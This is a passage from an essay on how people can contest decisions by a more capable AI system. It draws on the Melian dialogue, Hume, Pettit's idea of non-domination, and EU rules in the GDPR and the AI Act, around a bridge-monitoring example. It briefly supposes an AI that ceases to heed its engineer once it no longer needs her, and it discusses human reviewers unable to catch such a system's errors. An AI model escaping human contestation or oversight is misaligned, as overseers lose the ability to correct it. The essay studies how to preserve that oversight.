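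Who or what is arguing can also matter. Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Role of Trust in Argumentation*, asks whether someone who dismisses an argument outright because he distrusts its source breaks an epistemic norm. The answer seems to depend on whether he could check the argument. If the system points out that the engineer added two loads wrongly, its identity is irrelevant, because anyone can redo the sum. Its identity matters more for the comparison with eleven similar cracks, because the system chose which cracks to include.

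The council could therefore ask a colleague to check the calculations without knowing who wrote them. The council would consider who selected the evidence only after that check. This would reduce both prejudice against machines and awe of them. It would take longer, and the colleague might guess the author from the style.

### Arguing with a party that need not listen

In 416 BC Athens sent an army to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides presents the talks as a dialogue, which he must have composed at least partly himself. The Athenian envoys offer the Melians generous rules of discussion, with no long speeches and the right to interrupt and answer each point. But the envoys refuse to discuss justice, which they say matters only between parties of equal strength. The Melians object that the Athenians have come as judges in their own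 cause. They expect war if they win the argument and refuse to submit, and slavery if they lose it.

The Melians therefore argued from Athens's interests. They said that Athens might one day need mercy itself, and that attacking Melos would turn other neutral cities against it. The two sides also disputed whether Sparta would send help, and the Athenians correctly argued that it wouldn't. So the talks included some real argument, but nothing obliged Athens to act on a good reply. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children.

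David Hume gave a philosophical version of the envoys' position in 1751. He imagined rational creatures living among humans who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we wouldn't strictly owe them justice. For Hume, justice consists of conventions, such as respect for property, that people keep because everyone benefits. We would gain nothing by keeping such conventions with these creatures. If a visitor were as far above us as we are above Hume's creatures, we could rely only on its kindness.

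Hume's argument is more convincing about why strong parties accept rules than about what they owe to weak ones. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted Europeans to abandon all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, and he doesn't seem to have approved. An obligation can exist even when the weaker party can't enforce it. A debtor who is too powerful to sue still owes the money, and the reasons for sparing the Melians were just as good after Athens had ignored them.

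Argument can therefore bind a stronger party in the sense that the party can be wrong, or break its own commitments, whether or not anyone can punish it. To act on a good reason, the party also needs a motive, such as caring about being right or needing something from the weaker side. The visitor depends on the engineer to tell it what she saw at last winter's inspection, so it has some reason to keep her willing to talk. But that reason would disappear if it learned to manage without her.

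### Pettit on domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why people could have a complaint against even a kind and reasonable superior. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does so. A slave with a gentle master may do as he likes for years, but he is still unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill.

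Suppose the county gave the bridge system control of the barriers, and the system considered every objection and closed the bridge whenever someone gave it a good reason to. If no one could overrule it, the engineer's arguments would succeed only as long as the system kept considering them. On Pettit's view, the system or whoever controlled it would still dominate the people who used the bridge.

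Pettit thinks that power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it can contest its decisions effectively. The decisions must rest on reasons that people can dispute, and people must have a way to raise a dispute and a suitable forum to hear it. Unlike Hume's equality of strength, these conditions don't require the engineer to match the system. Institutions can give her the power she lacks, as the county does by requiring her signature on the closure order.

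Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that non-domination is impossible, because people strong enough to protect someone from domination could also join together to dominate her. This is a problem if freedom requires the complete absence of such power, but less of one if domination comes in degrees, since a system that one company can redirect overnight is more dangerous than an authority that thousands of people would have to agree to misuse. A mind that no institution could restrain would be a much harder case, and Pettit's theory implies that people should avoid creating one or putting themselves in its power.

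Domination might also work through language. Monti, who denies that chatbots are communicative agents, warns in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that they can gradually change the vocabulary people use to understand their needs and wants. If everyone came to call a one-in-fifty chance of collapse "routine", the engineer would still have the right to object, but she would find it harder to put her objection into words.

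### Contesting an automated decision in European law

To contest a decision in practice, a person needs the reasons for it, a reviewer who can change it, and a remedy if it was wrong. Without the reasons, she can't tell what to dispute. Without a reviewer who has real power, she can argue, as the Melians did, but her arguments can't change the outcome. Without a remedy, she is no better off even if her challenge succeeds.

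The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some of this. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. In these two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

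The words "based solely on" could have left a loophole in which one company calculates a score and another rejects customers because of it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it.

A later case dealt with the reasons. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She was puzzled because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, and another court asked the Court of Justice what that information had to include.

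The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a judgment of 27 February 2025 that requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

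This is close to what the engineer needed when she wanted to know whether a photograph or her own annoyance had changed a forecast. The words "actually applied" require the reasons that determined the decision, and a customer who is told what would have changed the result can test that claim. But a company could choose which changes to mention. It might tell her that she would have passed if she were ten years older, and leave out an error in her address that she could correct.

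As of late October 2026, Article 22 and the right of access that the customer relied on had not changed, but both were under review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that the changes could make automated decisions the default and reduce human intervention to a formality. The proposal would also let organisations refuse, delay or charge for access requests they considered abusive or excessive.

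EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have removed this plan's changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. But as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations between the institutions can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

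Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or education. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when a human makes the final choice.

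But Article 86 itself provides neither a reviewer nor a remedy. Under Article 85, anyone who thinks somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work but doesn't have to reverse the decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several member states had not appointed all the necessary authorities by mid-2026. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and the GDPR often does.

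It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions don't mention Article 86. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk, so it owes nobody an explanation.

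Human review can fail even where the law requires it. European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. When the system is far more able than the reviewer, competence is harder to ensure than authority, and the reviewer may approve everything because he can't see what is wrong. An organisation could test this by mixing 20 cases with known errors into his ordinary work. People would have some reason to appeal to him if he corrected 15 of them, but not if he corrected none.

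Neither law would help the engineer much. The forecast is about a girder rather than anybody's personal data, so Article 22 doesn't apply. If the system counts as a safety component in managing road traffic, it falls into the only category on the Act's list of high-risk uses that Article 86 excludes.

The county would have to write its own procedure. It could require the system to record the reasons for its forecast and its reply about the rust, and appoint a bridge surveyor from another county with the power to reopen or close the bridge. The remedy might be a new decision about this bridge and a corrected forecast for every bridge with the same type of gauge. The surveyor should also hear the system's objections if the engineer closes the bridge against its advice, because ambulance patients need someone to catch the engineer's mistakes too. The system could then contest the engineer's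 decision without controlling the barriers.
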